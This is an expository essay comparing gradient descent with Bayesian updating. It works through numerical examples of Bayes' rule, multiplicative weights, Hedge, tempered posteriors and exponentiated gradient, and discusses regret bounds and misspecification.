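# Does gradient descent approximate Bayesian updating? Multiplicative weights, exponentiated gradient and the posterior

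## Beliefs over hypotheses, losses and gradient steps

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs from evidence. It starts with several hypotheses, each holding a share of belief, and after an observation it multiplies each share by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis. Gradient descent is a method for fitting a model to data. It starts with a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, measures how badly the model predicts, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Variants of it train almost all neural networks. Bayesian updating multiplies and keeps track of many hypotheses at once, whereas gradient descent subtracts and keeps only one setting of the parameters. Even so, the two produce identical numbers in some cases, and in others their results are similar enough that researchers argue over how to explain the similarity.

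A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and the data alone do not determine which one training will find. In a Bayesian account, the prior, meaning the beliefs held before the data arrive, determines this. If training behaved like Bayesian updating, researchers could study the prior (for instance by examining what a network computes when its parameters are random) and use it to predict what training finds. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on a proposed universal theory of prediction, notes that a Bayesian analysis locates a learner's assumptions in its prior but does not justify them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that a built-in preference for simple solutions explains good predictions only if simple solutions are the right ones for the task.

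### Bayes' rule on two hypotheses

Suppose there is a list of hypotheses, each with a hypothesis weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. (Engineers also speak of the "weights" of a neural network, but those are its parameters, not shares of belief.) The weights before an observation are the prior, and the weights after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other as follows:

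new weight = old weight × p ÷ M

Here p is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and M is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses, using the hypotheses' weights. Dividing by M makes the new weights sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) reduces every version of the rule to the formula "conditional probability = unconditional probability × predictive power".

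A small example illustrates the rule and is a useful test for any other update. Hypothesis A has weight 0.01 and gave the observed outcome probability 0.9. Hypothesis B has weight 0.99 and gave it probability 0.1. Then M = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. The new weight of A is 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 1/12, or about 0.083, and the new weight of B is 11/12. A's weight grew more than eightfold because it predicted the outcome far better, but B still has more weight because it started with so much more.

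The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of A against B begin at 1 to 99. A gave the outcome nine times the probability that B gave it, so the odds rise to 9 to 99, which is 1 to 11. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log odds = old log odds + ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1)

The log odds of A go from −4.595 to −2.398, a shift of ln 9 = 2.197. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an article explaining this log-odds form, stresses that the size of the shift does not depend on the starting belief. If A and B had started with equal probability, the same observation would have moved A from 0.5 to 0.9. A's probability would have risen by 0.4 instead of 0.073, but its log odds would still have shifted by 2.197. An update rule that shifts A's log odds by some other amount, or by an amount that depends on the starting weights, is not Bayes' rule.

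### Log loss, and two ways to average it

Gradient descent reduces a loss, and the loss that connects it to Bayes' rule is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. A confident correct prediction has a log loss near zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In the running example, A has a log loss of 0.105 and B has 2.303. The difference, 2.197, is exactly the shift in log odds. Bayes' rule therefore amounts to subtracting each hypothesis's log loss from the logarithm of its weight, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1.

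In *Soft-Bayes*, Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) call log loss arguably the most fundamental loss, partly because minimising it is the same as maximising the probability of the observed data. It is also standard in machine learning, under other names. In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) derives it as the "cross-entropy loss" of a classifier and notes that this is the negative log-likelihood.

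There are two ways to compute a combined loss for several hypotheses, and the literature does not name them consistently. Mixture loss is the log loss of the averaged prediction. In the example, that prediction is M = 0.108, so the mixture loss is −ln 0.108 = 2.226. Averaged loss is the weighted average of the hypotheses' separate log losses, which is 0.01 × 0.105 + 0.99 × 2.303 = 2.281. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) calls these the "mix loss" and the "Hedge loss", and shows that the mix loss never exceeds the Hedge loss. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) at one point uses "mixture loss" for the averaged loss.

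The gap between averaged loss and mixture loss can be much larger than 0.055. Suppose that A always gives heads probability 0.9, B always gives heads probability 0.1, and the coin is fair. Over one head and one tail, each hypothesis loses 2.408 in total, so the averaged loss is 1.204 per toss whatever the weights are. With equal weights, the combined prediction is 0.5 every time and the mixture loss is 0.693 per toss. Blending A and B therefore helps a learner that minimises mixture loss, but not one that minimises averaged loss.

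The choice also affects what theorists can guarantee. Jun and Ohn combine K Bayesian forecasters, each with its own distribution over parameters, and compare the combination's total loss over T rounds with that of the best forecaster in hindsight. If they score each forecaster by the average loss across its distribution, their bound on the excess is proportional to √(T log K). If they score it by the loss of its combined prediction, the bound is proportional to log K and does not grow with T.

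### KL divergence

Comparing an update with Bayes' rule also requires a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. For distributions P and Q over the same list it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over the list of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the running example, P is the prior (0.01, 0.99) and Q is the posterior (0.083, 0.917). A contributes 0.01 × ln 0.12 = −0.021 and B contributes 0.99 × ln 1.08 = 0.076, for a total of 0.055.

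This equals the averaged loss minus the mixture loss. Bayes' rule makes the ratio of old weight to new weight equal to M ÷ p for every hypothesis. Substituting that ratio into the formula gives the weighted average of −ln p, which is the averaged loss, minus −ln M, which is the mixture loss. The difference between the two losses is therefore how far the observation moves the weights, measured in this direction.

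The direction matters because KL divergence is not symmetric, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The same change measured from posterior to prior is 0.106, nearly twice as much.

### The gradient step

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves against it:

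new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate η scales the step, so training is slow when η is too small. A step that is too large overshoots, because the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. Cho shows that if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step lowers the loss by at least (η − Lη²/2) times the squared length of the gradient. This guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L and falls to zero at η = 2/L.

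In a neural network, the loss is normally an average over all the training examples. There may be millions or billions of them, so computing the full gradient at every step would take too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient from one randomly chosen example. Minibatch SGD, the common variant in deep learning, averages the gradients over a small random batch. The sampled gradient equals the full gradient on average, but it is noisy. The noise remains even at a minimum, where the full gradient is zero but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. As Bandeira and colleagues describe it, SGD with a small fixed learning rate therefore reaches a neighbourhood of a local minimum, and the shape of that neighbourhood depends on the noise and the curvature of the loss.

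Suppose the parameters are the two hypothesis weights from the running example. Orseau and colleagues give the gradient of the mixture loss, whose entry for each hypothesis is −p ÷ M, or −8.33 for A and −0.93 for B. A step with learning rate 0.01 gives A a weight of 0.093 and B a weight of 0.999. These add up to more than 1 because gradient descent doesn't constrain the weights to be shares of belief. The standard repair is to move to the nearest pair of weights that sums to 1, which here means subtracting half of the excess from each. That leaves A at 0.047, whereas Bayes' rule put it at 0.083.

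Changing the learning rate can fix the mismatch, but only for one observation. With two hypotheses, the repaired step agrees with Bayes' rule when the learning rate is twice the product of the two current weights. In the example, that rate is 0.0198 at the start, but the update changes the weights, so the rate must be 0.153 for the next observation. So no fixed learning rate turns plain gradient descent on the weights into Bayes' rule. A closer match requires a different kind of step, or computing the weights from different parameters.

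### What "approximates" can mean

On the strictest reading, an algorithm approximates Bayesian updating if it holds nearly the same hypothesis weights as Bayes' rule after every observation. In the example, its weights would have to be close to 0.083 for A and 0.917 for B. Multiplicative weights is a family of algorithms that rescale each weight according to its loss, and it includes one that matches Bayes' rule exactly.

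On a weaker reading, the learner only has to make the same predictions as the Bayesian. Suppose A and B give a repeat of the outcome the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.1. The Bayesian prediction for it is then one twelfth of 0.9 plus eleven twelfths of 0.1, which is one sixth. A learner that stored only the number one sixth, and had no hypotheses, would match that prediction. It might go wrong later, since one sixth alone is not enough to work out the next Bayesian prediction.

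The third reading concerns many training runs. Suppose a procedure always ends with all its weight on one hypothesis, choosing A in one twelfth of its runs and B in the rest. No single run holds the Bayesian weights or makes the Bayesian prediction, but the distribution of results across runs is the posterior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and Skalse (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, test a claim of this kind for neural networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses a related idea, treating the parameter settings along one long, noisy run as approximate samples from the posterior. Evidence for this reading would not show that any individual gradient step resembles an application of Bayes' rule.

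So far, each hypothesis has been an entry on an explicit list, with its own stored weight. An ordinary neural network stores no such list, so we have to choose what counts as a hypothesis. We can treat every possible setting of the network's parameters as one. The weights on the hypotheses then become a probability density over parameter space, and Bayes' rule works as before. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) gives the continuous version. Alternatively, we can treat the functions that the network can compute as the hypotheses, so that two parameter settings with identical outputs count as the same hypothesis.

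These options lead to different priors, because a uniform prior over parameters can be uneven over functions. A toy network that multiplies its input by a × b, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, has nine parameter settings but only three functions. If all nine settings are equally likely, the function that always outputs zero has probability 5/9, because five settings produce it, and the other two functions have probability 2/9 each.

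Real networks show the same effect on a far larger scale. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work in which the probability that an untrained network's random parameters produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and is much higher for simple functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines whether any of this initial preference for simplicity is still visible after training.

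## Bayes' rule as a case of multiplicative weights

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys the family of algorithms that includes Bayes' rule and reduces most of them to one procedure, which researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory had discovered separately. The procedure is designed only to keep a learner's total loss low, and it requires no assumption about which hypothesis is true. Comparing it with Bayes' rule therefore separates the benefits of multiplying weights from those of having correct hypotheses.

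### The algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm is an early member of the family. Arora and colleagues illustrate it with a learner who predicts whether a share price will go up or down each day and loses a dollar for each wrong prediction. The learner listens to n experts, who may be badly informed or may copy one another. Every expert starts with weight 1. Each day, the learner chooses the prediction with more total weight behind it, then multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is at most 1/2. If most of the experts were wrong every day, their weights would soon shrink, whereas a simple majority vote would keep failing.

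This update matches Bayes' rule for one particular set of hypotheses. If η is 1/2, each mistake halves an expert's weight relative to the experts who were right. Bayes' rule does the same if every expert is a hypothesis that assigns probability 2/3 to its own prediction and 1/3 to the opposite outcome.

The general multiplicative weights algorithm replaces right and wrong with a cost between −1 and 1, where a negative cost is a gain. The options can be investments, strategies in a game or anything else that has a cost, but here they are hypotheses. Each round has three steps:

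1. The learner picks one of the n hypotheses at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The costs of all n hypotheses become known, and the learner pays the cost of the one it picked.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by 1 − η × its cost.

The learner's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. Because regret is relative to the hypotheses on the list, a learner with no regret can still perform poorly if all of them are poor.

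Theorem 2.1 of Arora and colleagues limits the regret. If η is at most 1/2, then for every hypothesis on the list,

learner's expected total cost ≤ hypothesis's total cost + η × S + ln n ÷ η

where S is the sum of the absolute values of that hypothesis's costs.

### Why the regret is small

The proof tracks the total weight of all the hypotheses, which starts at n. Let L be the weighted average loss in a round. The update multiplies the total weight by 1 − ηL, which is at most e^(−ηL). After the last round, the total weight is therefore at most n × e^(−η × learner's total loss), so it is small if the learner's total loss is large.

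The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of any one hypothesis, which is the product of that hypothesis's factors, 1 − η × cost. So if some hypothesis has a low total cost, its weight is still large, the total weight must be large too, and the learner's total cost cannot be high. To get the theorem, we take logarithms of the upper and lower limits on the total weight. When η is at most 1/2, ln(1 − η × cost) is at least −η × cost − η² × |cost|. Putting this into the lower limit and dividing by η gives the inequality.

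Arora and colleagues give a second proof, which uses the KL divergence from the best set of weights to the current ones. This divergence falls in any round where the learner's loss is substantially higher than the loss of the best weights. It starts at no more than ln n when the initial weights are equal, and it cannot be negative, so the number of such rounds is limited.

The learning rate appears in both extra terms in the theorem. A high rate makes η × S large because the weights change too much after each round, while a low rate makes ln n ÷ η large because the learner takes too long to shift weight away from bad hypotheses. Over T rounds S is at most T, so η = √(ln n ÷ T) minimizes the bound, and the regret is then at most 2√(T ln n). For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the rate is 0.026 and the regret is at most about 526, or 0.053 per round.

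### From Hedge to Bayes' rule

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced, replaces the linear factor with an exponential one:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × cost), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

For small learning rates, the two factors are nearly the same. With a loss of 1, both are about 0.974 at a rate of 0.026, but at a rate of 0.5 the linear factor is 0.5 and the exponential one is 0.607. The guarantee for Hedge has a slightly different middle term, but tuning the learning rate gives the same bound of 526 for losses between −1 and 1. For losses between 0 and 1, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a bound of √(2T ln n), which is about 372 here.

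Now let the cost be log loss and set the learning rate to 1. A hypothesis that gave probability p to what happened has a cost of −ln p, so its factor is e^(ln p), which is simply p. Rescaling divides by M, the weighted average of these probabilities, so the update is exactly Bayes' rule. (The same arithmetic describes natural selection, with fitness in the place of p.)

The linear factor does not work here because B's log loss is 2.303, so at a learning rate of 1 its factor would be −1.303 and its weight would become negative. Log loss has no upper limit, whereas Arora and colleagues' theorems assume costs between −1 and 1. So although Bayes' rule is a case of Hedge's update, the guarantee above does not cover it, and it needs a separate one.

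### One minimisation problem behind both

Hedge and Bayes' rule are also solutions to the same optimisation problem. Suppose a learner has old weights w and wants new weights q that put less weight on costly hypotheses without moving too far from w. Van der Hoeven and colleagues define the update as the choice of q that minimises

(average cost under q) + KL(q‖w) ÷ η

The solution takes only a few lines. Let Z be the sum of w × e^(−η × cost) over the list, and let h be the weights that Hedge would produce, which are w × e^(−η × cost) ÷ Z. Substituting these into the expression turns it into

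KL(q‖h) ÷ η − ln Z ÷ η

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = h.

With log loss and η = 1, Z equals M, so the lowest achievable value is −ln M, the mixture loss. In the running example, keeping the old weights gives an average log loss of 2.281 and a divergence of zero. Moving all the weight to A reduces the average log loss to 0.105, but the divergence from the old weights is 4.605, for a total of 4.711. The Bayesian posterior has an average log loss of 2.119 and a divergence of 0.106, for a total of 2.226, which equals −ln M.

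This form lets us compare Bayes' rule with gradient descent, which also trades a lower loss against distance from the old parameters. It also shows that changing the loss, the learning rate or the measure of distance gives a different algorithm. Exponentiated gradient, for example, uses the components of a gradient as the losses.

### Regret of 526 against regret of 6.9

For log loss, the argument about total weight becomes exact. Start 1,000 hypotheses at weight 1/1,000 each, and multiply by p in every round without rescaling. Each round then multiplies the total weight by exactly M, so after the last round the total is e^(−total mixture loss). It is still at least as large as the final weight of any one hypothesis, which is 1/1,000 × e^(−that hypothesis's total log loss). Taking logarithms gives

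total mixture loss ≤ hypothesis's total log loss + ln 1,000

The regret is at most 6.9, however many rounds the run lasts. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this bound as a lemma that holds for any sequence of outcomes. When the starting weights are unequal, the regret against each hypothesis is at most ln(1 ÷ its prior weight), a special case of a result in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017). In the running example, A starts at 0.01, so the Bayesian mixture's regret against A is at most 4.6.

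The 526 bounds the loss of a learner that has to pick one hypothesis at a time, whose expected loss is the average of the hypotheses' losses. The 6.9 bounds the log loss of a learner that can blend all the predictions into one. De Rooij and colleagues make the connection precise by splitting Hedge's regret into two parts. One part is at most ln n ÷ η and does not grow with time. The other is the sum of the "mixability gaps", the amounts by which the averaged loss exceeds a blended loss in each round. For bounded losses this sum can keep growing, and Jun and Ohn note that growth in proportion to √T is unavoidable in general. Every gap is zero for a Bayesian who predicts with the mixture under log loss, but the gaps would return if the same Bayesian had to draw one hypothesis from the posterior and incur its log loss.

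### Learning rates other than 1

Keeping log loss but changing the learning rate gives weights proportional to w × p^η. This is the tempered posterior, also known as the fractional or power posterior. In the running example, the first update turns out as follows:

| Learning rate | A's odds rise by a factor of | New weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.083 |
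| 2 | 81 | 0.450 |

A learning rate of 2 has the same effect as counting every observation twice. As the rate grows without limit, all the weight goes to the hypothesis with the best record so far, or is shared among those tied for best. At a rate of 0, the weights never change.

If the rate η is below 1, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. The mixture's regret is then at most ln 1,000 ÷ η, which is 13.8 when η is 0.5. The proof fails for rates above 1 because the blended prediction can do worse than the proof requires.

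Tempering also breaks a consistency property of Bayesian predictions. Suppose A and B have equal weight and give heads probability 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture's probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. A Bayesian who predicts one toss at a time gets the same answer, since the first head has probability 0.5 and the second then has probability 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.5, the second head has probability 0.70, and the product is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. The tempered learner therefore gives two different probabilities to the same event, depending on whether it predicts the tosses together or in turn.

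For a learning rate that changes during the run, Van der Hoeven and colleagues also distinguish a "greedy" version, in which each loss keeps the rate in force when it arrived, from a "lazy" version, which applies the latest rate to all the losses so far. With a falling rate, the greedy version gives early observations more influence than late ones, even if the order of the data carries no information. The two versions are equivalent when the rate is constant and the weights are free to take any values.

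### Costs that are not log losses

Many questions do not come with a probability for each outcome. Someone who wants to estimate a median, for instance, can score each candidate value by its absolute distance from the data without a theory of how the data arose. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that such a person can still update beliefs properly, with

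posterior ∝ prior × e^(−loss)

Bissiri and colleagues treat choosing a posterior as a decision, where a good choice should fit both the data and the prior. They measure the fit to the data by the expected loss under the posterior, and they add a second loss for moving away from the prior. They also require coherence, which means that updating on two observations in sequence must give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only the KL divergence meets this requirement. The posterior then solves the same optimization problem from which Hedge was derived, with a learning rate of 1. With log loss, the solution is the usual Bayesian posterior. With other losses it is called a Gibbs posterior, which they insist is a valid update in its own right and not an approximation.

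Coherence does not determine the scale of the loss, however. Suppose two candidate medians differ by 0.02 in their total absolute distance from the data, measured in metres. The update changes their odds by a factor of e^0.02, or about 1.02. In centimetres the difference is 2 and the factor is e^2, or about 7.4. The data and the best candidate are the same in both cases, but the strength of the resulting belief depends on the units. Log loss avoids this problem because probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes its scale.

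Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several ways to choose a multiplier for the loss. One is to make the expected loss from a single observation match the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with a normal prior, this recovers the multiplier that ordinary Bayesian inference would use. Another is to match the posterior's intervals to standard confidence intervals. They do not recommend any one method over the rest. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, says more bluntly that the general update's uncertainty is not guaranteed to mean anything until someone has calibrated the loss. This seems right. The coherence argument gives a good reason to multiply by an exponential of the loss, but it does not determine how confident the posterior should be.

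### When every hypothesis is wrong

Even with log loss, there is an argument for a learning rate below 1 when the true distribution is not among the hypotheses (misspecification). Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example with two hypotheses about a coin's probability of heads, 0.8 and 0.2. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is the better hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is about a 10% chance that the evidence favours 0.2. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be about 2 in 100,000.

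Bayes' rule does not account for this difference. Suppose the first 50 tosses include 22 heads and 28 tails, six more tails than heads. Starting from equal weights, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis are 4^6, or 4,096 to 1. Lowering the learning rate to 0.29 reduces the factor for each extra tail from 4 to 1.5, and the odds to about 11 to 1. Bayes' rule would use the same factor of 1.5 for a different pair of hypotheses, 0.6 and 0.4, one of which is true. So in this case tempering gives the same posterior as a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one.

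The journal version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), proves a general form of this result. In its setting, when the learning rate is low enough, the tempered posterior equals an ordinary posterior over a modified set of distributions that includes the true one. By standard theorems, the weight then gathers on the best of the original hypotheses, though this takes more data when the learning rate is low.

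Their main experiments use linear regression to predict a number from up to 50 input variables, only four of which matter. All the hypotheses assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, but in the data, half of the points have no noise and sit exactly at zero, while the rest are noisier than average. Even though the noiseless points lie on the correct line, standard Bayesian inference put most of its weight on overly complex models, and up to about 100 data points its squared error was around three times that of the best hypothesis. It recovered with more data, but more slowly with 100 input variables than with 50. When the noise was equal everywhere, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

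This does not contradict the regret guarantee, which concerns the log loss of the mixture. In the experiment, the mixture's log loss was excellent, and for a while better than that of any single hypothesis. The mixture could express low noise near zero and high noise elsewhere, which none of its components could. The weight was on hypotheses that were bad individually but useful in combination, and a combination can have a good log loss without having a small squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is the right choice for someone who cares only about log loss.

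Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a range of learning rates and keeps the one with the lowest averaged loss when predicting each data point from the earlier ones. In one version of the experiment, it chose a rate of about 0.4. Choosing the rate by mixture loss, as a Bayesian might, gives a value close to 1 and doesn't help, because the blending that caused the trouble also lowers the mixture loss.

It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy points have a little noise. But they also cite work in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real data sets. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) adds that whenever the tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they converge on the same hypotheses, even if all of them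 are wrong. The learning rate then affects at most the speed of convergence. It matters more in cases like the regression experiment, where the conditions for convergence may hold at a low rate but fail at a rate of 1.

There is also no agreed way to set the learning rate. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a recent proposal to choose it by checking whether data simulated from the posterior resemble the real data. In the standard Gaussian linear model, this check cannot distinguish between learning rates. Jewson also notes that a single rate cannot, in general, correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

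### What the weights mean

The regret guarantees don't require any hypothesis to be true or the data to be random. Arora and colleagues let an adversary choose the costs after seeing the learner's current weights, and the limit of 526 still applies. The limit of 6.9 for log loss also holds for every possible sequence. The guarantees therefore need much weaker assumptions than the usual justification of Bayesian inference, which assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct.

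But a guarantee that assumes so little does not justify reading the weights as degrees of belief. If the hypotheses are again 0.8 and 0.2 but the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. In about 37% of runs of 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 10, and the Bayesian odds then exceed a million to one in favour of one hypothesis. The regret is still within its limit, but the weight is badly mistaken as a degree of belief that this hypothesis is the better of the two.

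With Hedge, the weights also depend on the planned number of rounds. If the total losses of two hypotheses differ by 100, a learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds gives odds of about 14 to 1 between them, while a rate tuned for a million rounds gives odds of 1.3 to 1. This dependence is sensible for controlling losses, but the planned number of rounds is not evidence about which hypothesis is true.

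### A weight of zero never recovers

None of these updates can raise a hypothesis's weight from zero, however well it predicts, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The guarantee is also empty for such a hypothesis, since ln(1 ÷ 0) is infinite. In the minimisation problem, giving it any positive weight makes the KL divergence infinite.

A hypothesis that starts with a very small weight can still take the lead. If it starts at odds of one to a million and gives each observed outcome nine times the probability that its rival does, it is ahead after seven observations. With bounded costs and the learning rates allowed above, a weight that starts above zero never reaches zero. Bayes' rule, however, can reduce a weight to zero, when a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens.

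Gradient descent on the weights does not have this limitation, because it adds to the weights or subtracts from them. Suppose A has weight 0 and B has weight 1, and they assign probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to the next outcome, as before. Bayes' rule leaves A's weight at 0. A gradient step on the mixture loss with a learning rate of 0.01, followed by the same repair as before to make the weights sum to 1, raises A's weight to 0.04.

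## Exponentiated gradient and how far it is from Bayes' rule

Exponentiated gradient (EG) uses the same gradient as gradient descent but multiplies the weights instead of adding to them:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × gradient component), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

A weight of zero therefore stays at zero, as it does under Bayes' rule. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) introduced the update in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* and compared it with gradient descent in theory and in simulations. The update has the same form as Hedge's, with gradient components in place of losses. How close it comes to Bayes' rule depends on the loss function used to compute the gradient.

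### One trade-off, two updates

Kivinen and Warmuth study a learner that predicts a number by multiplying each of N inputs by a coefficient and adding the results. If each input is the probability that one of N hypotheses gave to an outcome, and each coefficient is that hypothesis's weight, the sum is the blended prediction M.

After each example, the learner should do better on that example without losing what earlier examples taught it, and the coefficients are its only record of those. Kivinen and Warmuth therefore look for new coefficients that minimise

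distance(new, old) + η × loss(new)

This is hard to solve exactly, because both terms depend on the new coefficients. They simplify it by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation, the old loss plus the gradient times the change in the coefficients. This linearisation is accurate when the update is small, and it gives a simple update for each choice of distance.

If the distance is half the squared length of the change, setting the derivative to zero gives

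new − old + η × gradient = 0

which is gradient descent. If the distance is KL(new‖old) and the coefficients must sum to 1, the condition for each coefficient is

ln(new ÷ old) + η × gradient component + constant = 0

The constant is the same for every coefficient, so it only affects the rescaling, and taking exponentials gives EG.

With two hypotheses, squared distance is the same whether a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0.01 to 0.02. KL divergence is about 20 times as large for the second move, because that move doubles the weight.

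Mirror descent generalises this recipe. Cichocki and Tempesta (2026), in *Group Entropies and Mirror Duality*, describe it as gradient descent with a Bregman divergence in place of the squared distance. A Bregman divergence measures how far a chosen convex function F at the new parameters lies above its tangent at the old ones. If F is half the sum of the squared parameters, the divergence is half the squared distance, and if F is the sum of w × ln w, it is the KL divergence. The update converts each parameter to a new coordinate using the derivative of F, subtracts η times the gradient, and converts back. For EG the new coordinate is the logarithm of the weight plus one, and subtracting from it divides the weight. Cichocki and Tempesta replace the logarithm with families of similar functions with adjustable settings, because standard EG has none and so cannot adapt to different kinds of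 data.

### Few relevant inputs or many

EG's coefficients are positive and sum to 1, which rules out most linear predictors. Kivinen and Warmuth remove this restriction by supplying every input twice, the second time with its sign reversed, and scaling the coefficients up to a total that the user sets in advance. For this signed version and for gradient descent, they give upper limits on the total squared error over a run of any length. If some fixed set of coefficients predicts perfectly and the learning rate is well chosen, the limits are:

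- gradient descent: (sum of the squared coefficients) × (largest sum of squared inputs)
- signed EG: 2 × (sum of the coefficients' sizes)² × (size of the largest input)² × ln 2N

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each −1 or 1, and the outcome is the sum of three of them. The limit for gradient descent is 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. For signed EG it is 2 × 9 × ln 2,000, or about 137. Adding another 1,000 irrelevant inputs doubles the limit for gradient descent to 6,000 but raises the limit for signed EG only to about 149.

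The order reverses when every input affects the outcome and the examples contain few non-zero inputs. Suppose the outcome is the sum of all N inputs, but in each example only one input is 1 and the rest are 0. The limits are N for gradient descent and 2N² ln 2N for signed EG. With 20 inputs, they are 20 and about 2,950.

These limits come from the distances used to derive the updates. As in the KL-divergence proof for multiplicative weights, each error brings the learner closer to the best answer, so the starting distance limits the total error. For gradient descent, the starting distance is a squared length, which is 3 in the sparse example. For signed EG, it is a KL divergence of at most ln(2N), which corresponds to the ln n in the regret bound for a Bayesian mixture of n equally weighted hypotheses.

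Signed EG's advantage shrinks if even the best coefficients leave some error. Both limits then have the form (√K + √B)², where K is the total error of the best coefficients and B is the limit without noise. In the sparse example with K = 1,000, the excess over K is at most about 6,460 for gradient descent and 880 for signed EG, a ratio of about 7, compared with 22 without noise.

Worst-case limits need not describe typical behaviour, so Kivinen and Warmuth also ran simulations. With 100 random inputs, each −1 or 1, and three relevant ones, the limits were 300 for gradient descent and 75.6 for signed EG, using the exact KL divergence from the starting weights instead of ln 2N for EG. Gradient descent's actual error clearly exceeded EG's worst-case limit, and in runs of this kind it typically approached its own limit as the run got longer. The order was the same with moderate noise. As they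 increased the number of relevant inputs, the gap shrank until the two algorithms did about equally well at around 25. This is close to the theoretical prediction, since the limits with the exact divergence cross between 23 and 24. In the dense case with 20 inputs, gradient descent learned one coefficient per example and made no errors after the twentieth.

EG also kept its advantage when the inputs were not independent. In one simulation, the inputs were all 256 products of eight variables, and the outcome was the sum of three of these products. Another simulation used 256 inputs, only one of them relevant, and successive examples were orthogonal. In that simulation gradient descent had a large loss, as must any algorithm whose coefficients are a weighted sum of the examples seen so far.

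Kivinen and Warmuth openly favour EG and consider the sparse case more natural. The blog post *Exponentiated Gradient* also praises the algorithm, particularly because its guarantee compares it with the best blend of the inputs and not just the best single input, but adds that gradient descent may be better when the best predictor combines many features. The simulations used artificial data and learning rates chosen with knowledge of the answer, so they show more about which problems suit each update than about how often those problems occur.

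### The loss for which EG is Bayes' rule

The averaged loss is linear in the hypothesis weights, so linearising it changes nothing, and each gradient component is that hypothesis's log loss. EG is then identical to Hedge with log loss. At a learning rate of 1 this is Bayes' rule, and other rates give the tempered posterior.

A learner that blends its hypotheses, however, incurs the mixture loss, −ln M. Its gradient component is −p ÷ M, so EG multiplies each weight by

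e^(η × p ÷ M)

Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by p ÷ M, while EG at learning rate 1 multiplies it by e^(p ÷ M). In the running example, where A starts at 0.01, Bayes' rule multiplies A's weight by 0.9 ÷ 0.108 = 8.33. EG multiplies it by e^8.33, or about 4,160, and B's weight by e^0.93, or about 2.5. After rescaling, A has weight 0.943 under EG, compared with 0.083 under Bayes' rule.

Projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid weights, moves the weights even further. At learning rate 1, the step and the subtraction that keeps the sum of the weights at 1 give A a weight of 3.71 and B a weight of −2.71. The nearest valid weights are 1 and 0, so a single observation reduces B's weight to 0, and no later multiplicative update can raise it.

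| Update | A's new weight, rate 1 | A's new weight, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered Bayes (EG on the averaged loss) | 0.083 | 0.01022 |
| EG on the mixture loss | 0.943 | 0.01076 |
| Projected gradient descent on the mixture loss | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| Moving that fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior | 0.083 | 0.01073 |

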